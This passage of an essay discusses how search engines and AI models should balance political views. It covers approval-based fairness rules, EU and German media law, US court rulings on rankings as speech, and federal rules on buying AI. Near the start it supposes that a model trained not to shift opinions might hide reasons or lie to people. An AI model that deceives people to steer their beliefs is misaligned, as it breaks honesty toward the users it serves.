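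Stray considers a simpler idea, that an AI system should never change anyone's political opinions. He mentions an experiment from early 2024 in which talking to language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A company could train a model until such conversations had no effect on voting intentions. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a model trained this way might hide those reasons or lie to keep people's opinions the same. Stray concludes that the shift towards Biden doesn't by itself show bias, because it matters whether good arguments or misleading omissions caused it.

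His standard could apply to a page of search results as well as to a written answer. Because it compares percentages within each side, it gives the 30% the same say as the 70%, but it doesn't require equal space. Opponents of compulsory voting might be satisfied with three strong essays and dissatisfied with five weak ones. The table has no row for this standard because what they would accept can't be calculated from the 70/30 split.

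Stray describes the rule in two ways that can conflict. The first requires equal approval from all sides, while the second chooses the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Suppose 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents think answer A is fair, while 60% of each group think answer B is fair. B wins under the first version, although both groups prefer A. A wins under the second, because at least 70% of each group think it is fair. The second version seems clearly better, since nobody gains from an answer that both sides like less.

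Either version gives power to people who refuse to be satisfied. Those who believe that Barack Obama was born in Kenya might reject any answer that calls the claim false. The rule would favour whichever answer annoyed them least, even if it left other readers unsure where he was born. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result and presents it as a default for when we lack more specific knowledge. It is an attractive default for disputes about values because it tests what people on each side think of an answer. For settled facts, an operator has that more specific knowledge and should use it.

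### What European law requires

No law that currently applies to search engines in Europe prescribes a mix of stances in their results. The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), whose strictest rules bind very large search engines and platforms. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), these are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. The European Commission and national regulators share enforcement.

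The companies must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from how their services work and are used. These include harm to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, such as media freedom and pluralism. The companies must consider whether the design of their algorithms contributes to those risks, according to the articles reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Peers (2026), a law professor, lists further duties, including reducing the risks, undergoing independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

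In the turnout example, a company could conclude that ten "yes" pages threaten public debate by hiding dissent, or that five "no" pages threaten it by spreading a false belief. The Act doesn't say which is right, so the answer depends on the company that writes the assessment and the officials who review it. This suggests why Griffin's *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* treats this kind of risk management as an arena for political power.

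The Act also requires very large services to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's interests from personal data). This protects privacy, but Google's results for general political queries already differ little between users, so turning off profiling would leave most one-sided lists unchanged.

Germany has a more specific rule in its Media State Treaty, an agreement between the country's 16 states. The rule covers "media intermediaries", and a document from Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, gives search engines as an example. Section 94 of the treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*) forbids intermediaries to discriminate against journalistic content whose visibility they strongly influence. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published ranking criteria, for or against a particular publication,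 without a good reason. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder publications.

The treaty's stated aim is to protect diversity of opinion, but the rule protects publishers more directly than readers. A newspaper that Google had singled out for demotion could complain to a state media authority, but a reader who got ten articles in favour of compulsory voting could not. The Thüringer Landesmedienanstalt's *MI-Satzung* (2024), the Thuringian media authority's version of the implementing rules, has applied since January 2025. It describes diversity of opinion as a variety of publications and providers, so articles from ten newspapers could meet that description even if they all agreed.

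### Rankings as speech in American courts

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what the government can require of search engines, but companies may adopt any standard of balance they like. In 2003, a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a lawsuit by Search King, a company whose ranking Google had lowered, ruling that the ranking was a protected opinion. *Of Course the First Amendment Protects Baidu's Search Engine* (2014), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, cites the case as a precedent for a better-known ruling about Baidu, a Chinese search engine.

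In *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al* (2014), people in New York who wrote in favour of democracy in China accused Baidu of leaving material about the Chinese democracy movement out of its American results. The Southern District of New York held that letting them sue over "editorial judgments about which political ideas to promote" would violate the First Amendment. *Judge Furman Rules That Search Engine Results Are Protected Speech*, an account by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the judge saw a strong argument that search results are immune from "most, if not all, kinds of civil liability and government regulation". But the judge limited the decision to the facts of the case. Both rulings came from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them.

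In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how social media companies remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. It also explained that a company engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. A law that required five of the top ten search results to oppose compulsory voting would therefore probably fail.

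The Supreme Court said it wasn't considering feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the company's own. Relevance-only ranking based on clicks might fit that description. The more a company insists that its software merely predicts what users want, the weaker its claim that the ranking expresses its opinion. Google's ranking probably qualifies as expression anyway, because the company demotes spam and favours reliable sources, but the Court hasn't decided the question for search engines.

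### Neutrality in AI that the US government buys

The US government has more freedom when it is a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

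The order binds agencies and applies to companies through their contracts with those agencies. It doesn't cover the answers that Google or ChatGPT gives the public, and it accepts that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. The truth-seeking principle resembles the evidence standard, but neither principle specifies how much space an answer should give each side.

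*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out how agencies must comply. Contracts must address both principles, and sellers must provide basic documents about their models and a way for users to report violations. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, which would show whether a model treats matching requests from the left and right differently. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

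Agencies have since taken different approaches. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 requires compliance with the principles and supplies contract templates. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, softened its wording after companies objected. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and can suspend its use at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, states that the clause took effect on 19 October and covers chatbots and similar tools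 that handle government data.

Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reports that experts raised concerns about free speech soon after the order. The order could affect the public if a company finds it cheaper to change a model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government. A company could avoid this by using customisable instructions that sit on top of a model, which Vought's memo mentions, to adjust only what agencies see.

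### A state's balance or a company's

A government that sets the mix of search results often has a stake in which views people see. If a ministry proposes fines for people who don't vote, and also decides how many of the top ten pages may criticise them, it controls part of the debate about its own plan. Its rule would apply to every search engine in the country, so users couldn't avoid it by switching. A later government could use the same power for the opposite purpose.

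The American order shows that a definition of neutrality can contain a political judgment. It describes unconscious bias and systemic racism as concepts that DEI brings into AI, although researchers and the public disagree about both. An assistant that discussed research on systemic racism might follow the truth-seeking principle and still look partisan to the official assessing it. A president with different politics could keep the order's wording about neutrality and replace the examples.

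A company's power is narrower than a state's, since it can't fine anyone for publishing a different list. It can change a bad rule more quickly than a legislature, and a competitor can offer another standard. But Google's choice affects most people who search, voters can't remove its managers, and users rarely notice what is missing. In the Baidu case, the same principle that would stop a state from imposing its own idea of balance also allowed the company to leave a democracy movement out of its search results.

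These dangers can also combine. The people who sued Baidu accused it of helping the Chinese government censor the government's critics. A company that hopes to sell AI to a government, or fears its regulators, could change its public search results without any law requiring it to, and call the change its own editorial judgment.

A state-defined mix seems to me the more dangerous of the two, because it leaves users with no alternative. This is a reason not to let governments choose the shares given to each view, but a law could still require a dominant search engine to publish its standard and let outsiders check its compliance. The standard might be, for example, equal weight for disputes about values and the best-supported answer first for questions of fact. Auditors could then use a metric like the Wasserstein distance to check how far the results are from the company's own target. Germany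 already has a somewhat similar rule against departing from published criteria, though it protects publishers and doesn't cover stances.

Such a law would work only if regulators could find out what a company was doing. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2025), a list of demands from the media authority of Germany's most populous state, asks for the power to investigate on the authority's own initiative and for intermediaries to be required to help establish the facts. Without these, it argues, the authorities can't reliably enforce the treaty's existing ban on discrimination.
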